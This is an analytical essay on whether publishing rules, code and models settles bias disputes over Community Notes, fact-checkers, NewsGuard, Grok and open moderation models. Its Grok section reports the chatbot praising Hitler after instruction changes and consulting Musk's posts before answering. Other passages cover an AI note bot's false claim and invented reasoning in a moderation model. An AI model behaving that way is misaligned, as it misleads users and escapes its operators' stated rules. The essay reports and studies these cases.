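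Indicator identified five accounts that protected Conservative Party posts from correction during Britain's 2024 general election. They rejected 97% of the notes on the posts they defended. They sometimes posted identical text arguing that a post needed no note, which makes it less likely that they were simply like-minded. There is evidence that they had an effect, because notes disappeared at a higher rate than usual on 84 posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and others tied to the party. Some of the group's objections were correct, and some of its efforts failed. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and X did not answer its questions.

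*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a study from Indiana University Bloomington, simulated a coordinated campaign to suppress notes. When about a fifth of the simulated raters coordinated against one group of notes, none of those notes appeared, while other notes appeared as usual. Such a campaign would reduce the number of published notes with the targeted slant, and outsiders could look for that drop in X's data. The simulation does not measure how often such campaigns happen.

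Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite danger, that a group could get a poor note displayed. Using X's real data, they estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes that scored below the median past the threshold for display. This estimate covers only the core formula, without the live system's other safeguards.

Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and X added a fix before they published. The fix recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors. If the result differs too much from the ordinary score, X holds the note back. X also looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns and can discard their ratings. Its rules forbid coordinated manipulation, and it may suspend accounts that take part.

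Selvam and colleagues could find the weakness because X publishes its code and data, but they acknowledge that the same files make an attack easier. They want better defenses rather than less disclosure. Their fix can only keep a note off the site, so it would not have helped in the British case. Discarding the ratings of accounts that act together might have helped, if X's system had detected those accounts.

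Coordination is also hard to prove from the public data. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that ratings often become more polarized after X displays a note, but its analysis could not clearly separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. If a note under the ballot post appeared and then vanished, anyone could look up the ratings that removed it, but those ratings wouldn't show whether the raters had coordinated or had each decided that the note was wrong. The study suggests that surveys or experiments could help tell these causes apart.

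### Half the notes from a few bots

Writing has become even more concentrated than rating. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism counted eight AI accounts that together wrote 5% to 10% of visible notes each day. The R Street Institute, a think tank, studied 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, the first seven months in which AI accounts took part. Its study, *AI Writers on Community Notes*, projected that AI might write 10% to 20% of all proposed notes by mid-2026, but in June X's Community Writer alone wrote 41%. *Briefing*, a column DiResta co-wrote for Indicator (2026), reports that by September six accounts that use the Community Writer produced more than half of visible notes.

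| Period | Accounts counted | Share of displayed notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% a day | CJR |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% | R Street Institute |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | Six Community Writer accounts | 55% | DiResta |

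Keith Coleman of X told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number of AI notes that appear. But people can approve a bot's note and still object to a few bots writing half of the notes.

Still, raters seem to like the AI notes. Among notes that received a verdict, the R Street Institute found that raters judged 88.8% of AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of human ones. On politics, X displayed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human ones. Each displayed AI note took about 304 ratings, compared with 908 for each human one. The institute concludes that AI participation could extend corrections to contested topics.

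The choice of posts may explain some of that advantage, since Li and Bakker found no clear gap between AI and human notes on the same posts after adjusting for timing.

Bots do not seem to have driven people out in those seven months, since human contributors kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. But the program was already having trouble keeping volunteers before bots arrived. Of the authors who started in January 2024, 67% wrote another note within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*.

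### Whose bots they were

The R Street Institute worried about this concentration mainly because nobody outside X knew who ran the AI accounts. It warned that a few operators could introduce a consistent slant, and that users could be left with far fewer notes if those operators withdrew. In May 2026 Indicator described the people with this power as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

DiResta and her co-authors found that six X accounts had written more than 90% of all AI notes in September. They matched the public data with a list of the accounts X has used for its Community Writer and other development work. Miller and colleagues mention in a footnote that this list is in the Community Writer's code, which Community Notes staff released with their paper on it around the start of October. Twitter had created Community Notes partly so that it would no longer decide what counted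 as misinformation, but DiResta and her co-authors argue that X "has ended up reclaiming much of that power".

Miller and colleagues reply that human raters still control what appears, and that the Community Writer follows the same rules as other bots and runs outside the company's internal systems.

DiResta, whose own bot competes with X's, argues that equal rules still favor the company. X's bots drafted about 240,000 notes in June, of which about 3,600 reached readers. An outsider would have to pay for that much computing, for the use of Grok, and for searches of X, where the context for a correction often appears in another post. When X's bots and another AI bot both covered a post, X's bots were first 90% of the time.

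The quotas also restrain X less than they seem to. According to Miller and colleagues' figures, X's bots submitted at least 40,000 notes in four weeks, or about 1,400 a day. The limit is 500 per account, so X could reach that total only by running several accounts. Other operators may do the same, but each new account has to earn a high quota, and few volunteers could afford to fill it.

The two sides also disagree about how good the company's notes are. DiResta and her co-authors calculate that raters find about 9% of them helpful when deleted notes count as failures, which is about the same as other leading bots and worse than some of the most prolific human writers. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer has the highest success rate of any group, but they leave out notes that received too few ratings to be judged. Its lead over other bots is narrowly statistically significant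 (p = 0.037). Anyone can check both calculations, but the data can't show which comparison is fairer.

### The owner's complaint

Elon Musk's behavior has added to suspicion about X's control of Community Notes. According to CJR's *Will Elon Musk Break with Community Notes?* (2025), he praised the system for two years, partly because it relied on ordinary users rather than fact-checkers, whom he has called "evil" and "biased". The Washington Examiner's *Musk accuses governments of manipulating X Community Notes* (2025) reported that on February 20, 2025, he wrote that the system was "increasingly being gamed by governments & legacy media" and that he was working to fix it.

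The dispute was over the approval rating of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. President Trump had said it was 4%, and notes had cited a poll that put it at 57%. Musk argued that Zelensky controlled the poll, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk wants to 'fix' Community Notes on X*. CJR reported that other surveys also put the rating in the 50s or 60s, and that Musk gave no evidence that Community Notes had been gamed. If governments had organized the ratings of notes, the public data might have contained signs of it. But Musk objected to the note's source, and he turned against the procedure when it contradicted a claim he supported, much as losers did in the Swedish experiments on fair procedures.

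Notes on Musk's own posts were disappearing in the same weeks. The Tow Center found that he posted nearly 800 times between February 16 and 23, and that at least five of those posts received a note. Only two of the notes were still visible when CJR published its article on February 27. Musk had also called a note on one of his interviews "false". Another note, under that comment, said that X was not supposed to choose which notes appear, and it disappeared too.

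The builders of Community Notes say that nobody at the company has an override button. On its help page, X says that notes "cannot be edited or modified by our teams". One innocent explanation for the missing notes is that a note on a famous person's post attracts many more raters once it appears, and their votes can remove it. Someone could test this by running the published program on the ratings from that week. CJR counted the missing notes but did not report such a test.

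Even without an override button, X could change the formula or the rules about who may rate. CJR mentions that users speculated Musk's "fix" might do one of these. It also reports that someone at xAI told Grok that month to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Users discovered this because Grok displayed its reasoning. xAI reversed the change and said an employee had made it without asking. A change to the scoring formula of Community Notes should be easier to detect, since X publishes the code and anyone can compare its results with the notes on display.

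X also controls access to the data. Any registered user can download it under X's developer terms, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, which follows the share of notes written by AI accounts, depends on this data. When the tracker was new, Indicator warned that X's data feed "occasionally pauses without explanation".

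### What publication has settled

Outsiders had counted the notes for months, but they learned who ran the leading bots only when X published its own list of accounts, about a year after AI writers joined the program. The disclosure strengthened critics' case, because they could stop speculating about unknown operators and ask whether a platform should write most of the corrections it displays. The answer depends on what people think X has a right to do, which more data won't settle.

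Selvam and colleagues' discovery of a weakness was another partial success for transparency. Academics and X's staff used the same files, agreed on the problem and changed the system, but this did not settle any accusation about a particular election or note.

The public data lists contributors under pseudonyms, which can hide organizations as well as volunteers, so reporters have had to find out who is behind them. Indicator traced the most active contributor to Web3 Antivirus, a security company that uses automation to post warnings about cryptocurrency scams. Its notes may be useful, but users could not have learned from the public data that a business was writing them.

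Openness can also produce false accusations. In October 2025 an AI account proposed a note claiming that MSNBC's footage of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The footage was current. Raters never approved the note, so X's safeguard worked as intended and the note never appeared under the video. But screenshots of the draft spread and misled people. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The bot eventually corrected its claim.

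Closed systems avoid much of this trouble because outsiders can't examine them. Nudo and colleagues observe that researchers study Community Notes more than similar programs because its data are accessible. People who learn that a fifth of X's raters give four-fifths of the ratings may consider Community Notes less fair than a rival that has never released such a figure. Similarly, the Mechanical Turk workers judged a biased algorithm more harshly when they read that its workings were public. The studies of manipulation and concentration analyzed ratings and accounts, so they can't show whether X's users became less willing to accept notes after these problems became public.

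## Why have published rules not ended disputes over other fact-checkers?

Publishing rules can satisfy people who complain that they can't see how a judge works, but most critics of professional fact-checkers and of the ratings company NewsGuard object to which claims the judge picks, who is in charge, or whether anyone should have the job. If the judge's operator published every file it had, critics who object to secrecy would have what they asked for, even if they disliked what they read, but those who object to the judge's authority would have no more reason to accept that authority than before.

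People do the judging in two of the four cases below, and the chatbot Grok does it in the third. The fourth is Twitter's ranking program, which determined how many people saw claims but did not judge them.

### Professional fact-checkers

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit, published a code of principles in 2016. Organizations that sign it promise to hold all sides to the same standard, show their sources, disclose their funding, explain their methods and correct mistakes openly. Outside assessors check whether they comply, and the network publishes the assessments. When Facebook began paying outside fact-checkers in December 2016, it required them to have signed the code. These fact-checkers also explained each verdict in an article, so they offered both accessibility and explainability.

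Many Republicans still thought fact-checkers were biased after the fact-checkers published their code. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2019, more than two years after the code became public, 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favor one side, compared with 47% of independents and 29% of Democrats. Probably few respondents had heard of the code, so the survey can't show how people react to reading it.

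When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking program, its executives objected to the fact-checkers, their selection of claims and the power attached to their verdicts, not to hidden methods. *The collapse of trust in facts* (Watt and Riedlinger, 2026) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg called fact-checkers "too politically biased" and said they had destroyed more trust than they had created. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, wrote that experts have biases, which "showed up in the choices some made about what to fact check". He added that a program meant to inform people had too often become a tool to censor them.

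The fact-checkers had a strong answer to the charge of censorship, because Meta decided what happened to the posts they rated, including how far to reduce their reach. Aaron Sharockman, the executive director of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, said that if Meta was upset about having created a tool to censor, it should look in the mirror. Meta had also limited which claims its partners could select by forbidding them to flag false posts by politicians.

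The fact-checkers' answer on selection is weaker, because they did choose what to check, within Meta's limits. A list of every claim they checked would show how many came from each party. Judging whether their selection was fair would also require a list of the claims that deserved checking, and the two parties would not agree on one.

Meta's replacement for its fact-checkers publishes less than they did. The company adopted its own version of Community Notes, at first using X's published algorithm. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, said that Meta had promised to release data "on par" with X's. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) reported that by November Meta was publishing only a dashboard of about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours. He found a fuller data feed behind the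 dashboard and collected 6,519 notes from the month before the midterm elections. The feed left out notes that raters had not approved, so outsiders couldn't study them as they can on X.

About a quarter of the notes were about American politics, and some corrected politicians, whom the fact-checkers had not been allowed to check. But many notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of fact-checks.

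The two programs also cover different claims. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 3.0% of those on Instagram and 20.5% of those on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old American program, and that its system is newer than X's. The low share on Instagram and Meta's higher daily count can both be right, because volunteers pick different posts from professionals. Mantzarlis's measure uses AFP's choices as the standard, and Meta had complained about how fact-checkers choose what to check.

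Still, some of the missing notes addressed false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Angie Holan, the IFCN's director, told Mantzarlis she fears that the program only appears to correct falsehoods, while the most polarizing claims "go unnoted". Her fear matches what happened on X with the rumor about votes in Los Angeles.

In September 2026, Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Bell (2026), in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, reports that the company has suggested its work with traditional fact-checkers could end. Watt and Riedlinger say that Meta also had political and economic motives for its 2025 decision, and that other companies withdrew money and support afterwards. If they are right, more disclosure by the fact-checkers would probably not have saved the program.

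### NewsGuard

NewsGuard mainly rates news sites. Its journalists have scored more than 35,000 publishers, and advertisers use the scores to decide where to place ads. NewsGuard publishes its nine criteria and the points for each in *Website Rating Process and Criteria*. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none, and a perfect score is 100.

Anyone can use these rules to work out how much a finding costs. Suppose NewsGuard decides that a site regularly publishes false content:

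- The site fails the heaviest criterion and loses 22 points.
- NewsGuard lists that failure as a reason for failing the next criterion, on responsible reporting, which costs another 18.
- If the site also leaves its false claims uncorrected, it loses 12.5 more.

One dispute about accuracy can lower a NewsGuard score from 100 to 47.5 and the rating from "High Credibility" to "Proceed with Caution". The rules cannot settle that dispute, because the test is whether the false content reaches a level that, "in NewsGuard's judgment", shows disregard for accuracy.

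NewsGuard explains each rating in a written report that includes its evidence and any comments from the publisher. The company contacts publishers before it publishes a failing mark, which gives them the chance to be heard that research on procedural justice recommends. In *Why Should You Trust Us?*, it contrasts itself with "a black box algorithm". But it sells access to its ratings, so a critic who wants to count scores by political leaning may have to pay for them.

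Sites on both left and right have objected to low ratings from NewsGuard. The left-wing site Consortium News sued for defamation, and a federal court dismissed the suit in 2025. The most powerful critics have been Republican regulators. Carr (2024), then a member of the Federal Communications Commission and now its chairman, wrote to four technology companies that NewsGuard belonged to a "censorship cartel" and billed itself as the internet's arbiter of truth. He accused it of rating Chinese propaganda above some American publications, penalizing sites that reported on the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, and applying its rules unevenly. He also objected to a member of its advisory board. He raised secrecy only in a footnote, which quoted a House committee that was investigating whether NewsGuard could be a "non-transparent agent" of censorship.

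NewsGuard answered that every statement Carr made about it was false, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Fact-Checking Group Rebuts FCC's Carr Over 'False Reports'* (2024). In its *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), NewsGuard points out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the Washington Examiner higher than the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller higher than the Daily Kos. These examples are good evidence against the charge that it is lenient with left-leaning outlets, but NewsGuard chose them, so they can't show whether its ratings are even-handed overall.

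The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had also accused NewsGuard of censoring conservatives, demanded the company's records in May 2025, including documents on how it arrives at its ratings. The agency later specified that it wanted internal correspondence about developing the method. NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages but argued that the First Amendment protected its deliberations. This dispute did concern secrecy, because published criteria don't reveal how staff apply them, and NewsGuard did not want the government to read the internal discussions that would.

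In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson denied in March 2026 that the FTC was retaliating. He described the demand sent to NewsGuard as one of 17 still outstanding in an investigation of whether advertising companies had illegally agreed to boycott certain publishers. On this account, the FTC was objecting to coordination among competitors, regardless of how NewsGuard judged anyone's journalism.

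The FTC's orders against advertising agencies go further. In June 2025 it let the agencies Omnicom and Interpublic merge on condition that the new company not make agreements to steer advertising based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. After comments from Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, and others, the FTC revised the order in September to define such viewpoints as including views on the truth of news reporting and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". That definition covers most of what NewsGuard rates, and it would still do so if NewsGuard were more transparent.

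In April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's documents. It told the court it no longer needed them because a settlement with WPP, Publicis and Dentsu had resolved the issues, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The settlement stops those agencies from using judgments like NewsGuard's to direct money unless an advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC says a later order against Havas means that all six of the largest agencies are now under similar restrictions. So the FTC stopped seeking the documents once it had limited who could use the ratings.

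NewsGuard had sued in February, and Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC while the case continued because she thought the company had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and at a hearing on October 6, 2026, the appeal judges also asked its lawyer what harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. They had apparently not ruled by early December.

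### Grok's instructions

On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day its maker, xAI, said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the chatbot's *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. This was the second such episode, after the February change that told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. In response to users' objections to secret tampering, xAI put the instructions on GitHub, invited comments, and promised that employees could no longer change them without review.

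Grok's published instructions could themselves start an argument. One line told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", which some readers would take as a sign of independence and others as bias.

Musk was also unhappy with Grok's sources. In June he called one of its answers about political violence a "major fail" and accused it of repeating legacy media. In early July, xAI added instructions to the public file for Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, condemned the posts. xAI deleted many of them and removed the instruction about "politically incorrect" claims from the file.

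Outsiders could see that line, when xAI had added it and when it disappeared, and many concluded that it had caused the outburst. On July 12 xAI instead blamed an update to other software feeding the bot, which it said had brought back a set of old instructions for about 16 hours. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said it had found the lines responsible by testing different versions of the instructions.

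Nobody outside xAI could check this by running the same tests, because the old instructions weren't in the current public file and the model was closed. Outsiders also had to take xAI's word that the file matched what the bot was using, and the July explanation showed that the two sometimes differed. Publication was still useful because it let people ask xAI about a specific change within hours.

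The same month, when users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on subjects such as the war in Gaza, it sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison and others noticed this because Grok displayed its searches. No published instruction called for these searches, and a system prompt doesn't show habits that a model learned in training. xAI later explained that the model had identified xAI as its maker and searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company changed the instructions to stop this.

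Publishing a model's rules also doesn't show how often the model is wrong. Watt and Riedlinger cite Digital Forensic Research Lab research on more than 130,000 posts about the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, which found that Grok regularly failed to tell real footage from AI-generated video.

Some objections to Grok had little to do with its published instructions. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to its fact-checks because Grok's name was attached to them. A Democrat who distrusts Musk could read every instruction, find nothing wrong, and still object to his company settling arguments about ballots.

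### Twitter's ranking code

On March 31, 2023, five months after Musk bought the company, Twitter published much of the code that chooses posts for its main feed. It withheld the training data and the code for advertising and parts of its safety systems.

Readers learned a good deal from it. The program estimated how likely a user was to respond to a post in various ways, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added up the results:

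score = 0.5 × chance of a like + 1 × chance of a retweet + 13.5 × chance of a reply + …

Reports had a weight of −369. A reply counted as much as 27 likes, so a post that started a fight about dead voters could outrank one that people liked without replying to. The program also favored posts by paying subscribers. Users could learn these company priorities from the rules alone and argue over them.

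A set of labels in the code drew the most attention. They marked whether a post's author was Musk, a "power user", a Democrat or a Republican, which seemed to confirm several suspicions. In February the newsletter Platformer had reported that engineers boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 after he complained about his audience. People across the political spectrum also suspected Twitter of favoring the other side.

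Twitter's engineers replied that they used the labels only to collect statistics on whether a change to the program affected one group more than another. Musk said he had not known about the labels and that they should not be there. The company removed them from the public code the same day.

The engineers' explanation is plausible, since the labels appeared in measurement code and not in the scoring formula. Deleting them therefore did little for critics who feared partisan bias, because a company has to count posts by party to find out whether its program treats the parties alike. Readers also could not use the published files to confirm or refute the report about Musk's posts. Without the trained models and live data, they could not reproduce anyone's feed, and they could not verify that Twitter was running the published code.

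### What more disclosure could settle

The word "bias" covers several of these complaints, but an operator can answer only some of them by publishing more.

| Objection | What it concerns | Could publishing more answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone secretly changed Grok's instructions | Secrecy | Yes, if outsiders can confirm that the published text is the one in use |
| Twitter boosts its owner's posts | Secrecy, and the person in charge | Partly: running code and data could test the claim, but he would still own the company |
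| NewsGuard applies its rules unevenly | Secrecy about how staff apply the rules | Partly: open scores would help, but critics could still dispute each finding |
| Fact-checkers pick on one side | Selection of claims | Partly: a full list shows what they checked, but not what they should have checked |
| A NewsGuard adviser is partisan | People in charge | No: the name is already public |
| Nobody should tell advertisers or users which news to believe | Right to judge | No |

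The complaints about secrecy got the quickest response. xAI published its instructions a day after it admitted the tampering, and Twitter deleted its labels within hours. The disputes over authority moved slowly, and the side with more power changed the arrangement. Meta ended its contracts with fact-checkers and the FTC restricted the agencies that buy advertising, and neither had to show that the published rules were bad.

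Objections to a judge's secrecy are sometimes hard to distinguish from objections to its authority. A person may complain about secrecy because it sounds more reasonable than saying the judge belongs to the wrong party. Someone else may object to a judge's authority only because past secrecy destroyed their trust, and a long record of openness might eventually change their mind. The Republican neighbor who calls the label on the ballot post rigged could be either kind of person. A platform could find out by asking what the neighbor would need to see to accept a verdict they disliked. If the answer is "nothing", the neighbor is objecting to the judge's authority.

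These four cases also exaggerate how often publication fails. They are well known because powerful people or large groups kept complaining, while users reassured by the IFCN's code or NewsGuard's criteria had no reason to speak out. Nobody can tell how much worse the disputes would have been if the rules had been secret, because there are no similar organizations with secret rules to compare.

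## What can outsiders check when a moderation model is published?

Once a company publishes a moderation model, anyone with a suitable computer can run it on any post, as often as they like, and measure whether it treats claims about one party more harshly than the same claims about the other. Nobody outside xAI could test the company's explanation for Grok's praise of Hitler, because that model was closed. Even with a published model, outsiders can't tell from the files whether a platform uses it or which posts the platform runs through it. Two honest auditors can also draw opposite conclusions from the same results.

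### Models that read the policy

The classifier that scored the ballot post at 0.91 was trained on posts that people had labeled. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a classifier of this kind is not given the policy and has to infer it from the labels, so a platform that changes its rules must train the classifier again. The gpt-oss-safeguard model, released in October 2025, takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict and its reasoning. A platform could run the ballot post with a definition of "misleading" that covers true statements with missing context, then delete that part of the definition and run the post again to see whether the verdict changes.

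OpenAI released the weights of its moderation model in two sizes under a license that lets anyone use and modify them. The larger version fits on a single data-center chip, according to its model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, so a university laboratory could run it.

In August 2026 the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters. Users write their policy as a yes-or-no question and get back a score for how likely the answer is to be yes (Mistral, *Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026). Two more models followed in October. Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B scores a text on several categories at once, according to Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak's *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (2026). Zentropi's CoPE-B-S1 answers many policy questions in one pass, according to the company's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026). Most open-weight safety models of 2026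 accept the user's own policy, Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*. ROOST is a nonprofit that supports open safety tools.

Open models now moderate content about as well as closed ones. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) found that open models detect harmful posts on the social network Bluesky as accurately as proprietary models do. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found a modest gap on a random sample of Bluesky posts. Google's open Gemma 4 had an F1 score of 0.52, compared with 0.60 for its closed Gemini 3.5 and 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful posts caught.

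But Bluesky's labels in that study cover things like pornography, threats and rudeness, not misleading claims. Judging a claim requires knowledge of the world as well as a policy, and gpt-oss-safeguard has little such knowledge. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that without web access the larger model answered 14% of a set of short factual questions correctly and 82% incorrectly. No such model would have information on when the county's voters died. The platform would have to give the model the clerk's statement along with the post, and an auditor would need to know what evidence the platform supplied.

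### What each file is good for

Outsiders can use the weights to test the model's verdicts, the policy text to see what the operator told the model to look for, and the code to see what the platform does with the result.

The policy text is weak evidence of how a model will judge posts without the weights, because models interpret the same rules differently. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen 3.5, Bluesky's full policy, divided into 177 rules. The two models usually agreed. When they disagreed, Gemma 4 often called a post rude and tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 called it acceptable and tended to cite the exceptions. About 40% of the rules never came up in either model's justifications.

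A model may also follow its training instead of the policy where the two differ. Ponak calls this an open evaluation question and notes that a model can score well on a benchmark just because its built-in judgment happens to match the benchmark's rules. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, add that a platform's policy may be only one layer of instructions, ranked below those of the company that made the model.

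OpenAI warns that the reasoning gpt-oss-safeguard displays for a verdict can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. According to the model card, the raw reasoning is for developers and safety staff, not general users, so the Republican neighbor would see an edited version at best. Other open models give no reasons for their verdicts. WildGuard, one of four moderation models audited in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), has accessible weights but reports only whether a request is harmful, without naming the kind of harm.

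### A thousand pairs of posts

Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 pairs of posts about elections. The posts in each pair are identical except that one names Republicans and the other names Democrats. The auditor runs all 2,000 through the model with the same policy and gets these results:

| | Model flags the Democratic version | Model passes the Democratic version |
|---|---|---|
| **Model flags the Republican version** | 150 pairs | 60 pairs |
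| **Model passes the Republican version** | 40 pairs | 750 pairs |

In 900 pairs the model treated both versions alike, so only the other 100 bear on whether it leans. If the party's name made no difference, each of those 100 would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 400 / 100 = 4.0

A value of 4.0 gives a p-value of about 0.046, so an even-handed model would produce a split at least this lopsided in about one audit in 22. This is moderate evidence that naming Republicans makes the model somewhat more likely to flag a post. The effect is small. The model flagged 21% of the Republican versions and 19% of the Democratic ones, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 4 points. The test can't show whether anyone intended the gap.

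The result is also borderline. The formula is an approximation that puts the p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, but an exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.057. From the same 100 pairs, one analyst could report that the model is biased and another that the audit found no significant bias. Unless they agree on a method beforehand, each can pick the one that gives the result they prefer.

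The pairs are hard to write because swapping the party in a real claim can make a true statement false, and an accurate model should treat the two versions differently. Using invented counties and candidates reduces this problem. Verdicts may also differ within some of the 100 pairs because of randomness, since a model can give different answers to the same post. Majumdar and colleagues turned off the setting that makes outputs vary. An auditor could also run each post twice and count how often the verdict changes.

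Anyone who can send posts to a closed model can run the same test, but the company could change the model halfway through. If the weights are published, a second auditor can repeat the test on the same model years later. Outsiders can also test for things the maker didn't. The only bias test in OpenAI's technical report uses questions about social stereotypes and doesn't compare political parties.

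### When two fair tests disagree

Now suppose the developer fixes the problem, and a new audit finds an even split of 50 pairs each way. A platform runs the model on 10,000 real posts from Republicans, 800 of them misleading, and 10,000 from Democrats, 400 of them misleading. The model catches 80% of the misleading posts from each party and wrongly flags 2% of the accurate ones.

| | Republican posts | Democratic posts |
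|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts flagged | 640 of 800 | 320 of 400 |
| Accurate posts wrongly flagged | 184 of 9,200 | 192 of 9,600 |
| Total flags | 824 | 512 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 22% | 38% |

Republicans can correctly complain that the model flags their posts 61% more often, and Democrats that a flag on one of their posts is much more likely to be a mistake. The developer can also correctly reply that the model has identical error rates for both parties and ignores party names.

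Fixing the complaint about unequal numbers of flags makes the complaint about unequal detection rates worse. If the platform withdrew Republican flags at random until each party had 512, it would catch about half of the misleading Republican posts and 80% of the misleading Democratic ones. The conflict disappears only if both parties post misleading claims equally often, or if the model never errs and people accept that an accurate judge may flag one side more.

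Differences like this occur in practice. The bots that users consult on X more often rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. The two sides would also dispute the figures of 800 and 400, and the weights can't settle that dispute because they contain the model's judgments, not the truth about the posts.

Swapping names misses another kind of slant. A model might be more likely to flag any post about dead voters, whichever party it accuses. If Republicans post about dead voters more often, the model will flag their posts more often and still pass the test. Whether that is bias depends on how many of those posts are misleading.

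### Around the model

An auditor who found the 60–40 split couldn't tell from the released weights where it came from, because the weights reflect the training data but don't include it. Mistral says it combined public datasets with different labeling conventions and had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one policy but not a similar one. A slant could come from either source or from the general-purpose model Mistral started with.

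A model can also be published without the policy that a platform gives it. OpenAI leaves the policy to whoever runs gpt-oss-safeguard, but in March 2026 it released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). A small platform that adopted such a policy for elections would be enforcing rules written by the model's maker. Neumann and colleagues worry about who takes part in writing the rules. Policy specialists used to draft them and adjust them with moderators and other experts, ideally in dialogue with users, whereas a prompt is written for a machine. They add that some moderators may prefer to keep prompts private. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules that its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues had to use those of Hive, the company whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels.

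The choice of which posts to review can also introduce bias. Running a reasoning model on everything is slow and expensive, so for some subjects OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content for its own system, Safety Reasoner, to review. If a platform's first stage sent 10% of Republican posts and 5% of Democratic ones to the second stage, an even-handed second stage would still label about twice as many Republican posts as Democratic ones, and an audit of that stage alone would find nothing wrong.

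Outsiders can check which posts a model selects if the platform publishes its posts and moderation decisions, even when the model is secret. Bluesky publishes both, and Majumdar and colleagues took 1,000 posts that it had left unlabeled but that closely resembled labeled ones. They judged that 34.6% of them broke the rules. On X, the model that chooses posts for the Community Writer uses the author's follower count, whether the account is verified, and how the author's earlier notes fared, according to Miller and colleagues. Researchers could use the model's published training code to test whether it repeatedly selects the same politicians' posts.

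Openness also helps people who want to evade a moderation model.

### Is it the same model?

The gap between a published model and the one in use can be substantial. OpenAI tested its public models and its internal model, Safety Reasoner, on applying several policies to each text and getting every one right. Safety Reasoner succeeded 52.2% of the time and the larger public model 46.3%. OpenAI says that the two are different, but a platform could publish one model and run another without saying so.

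The simplest check is to replay decisions. If the platform publishes a log of each post, the policy in force, the evidence supplied and the verdict, an auditor can run the published model on the same inputs and compare verdicts. If the system in use disagrees with the published model on 1% of posts, replaying 300 randomly chosen decisions has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of turning up at least one mismatch.

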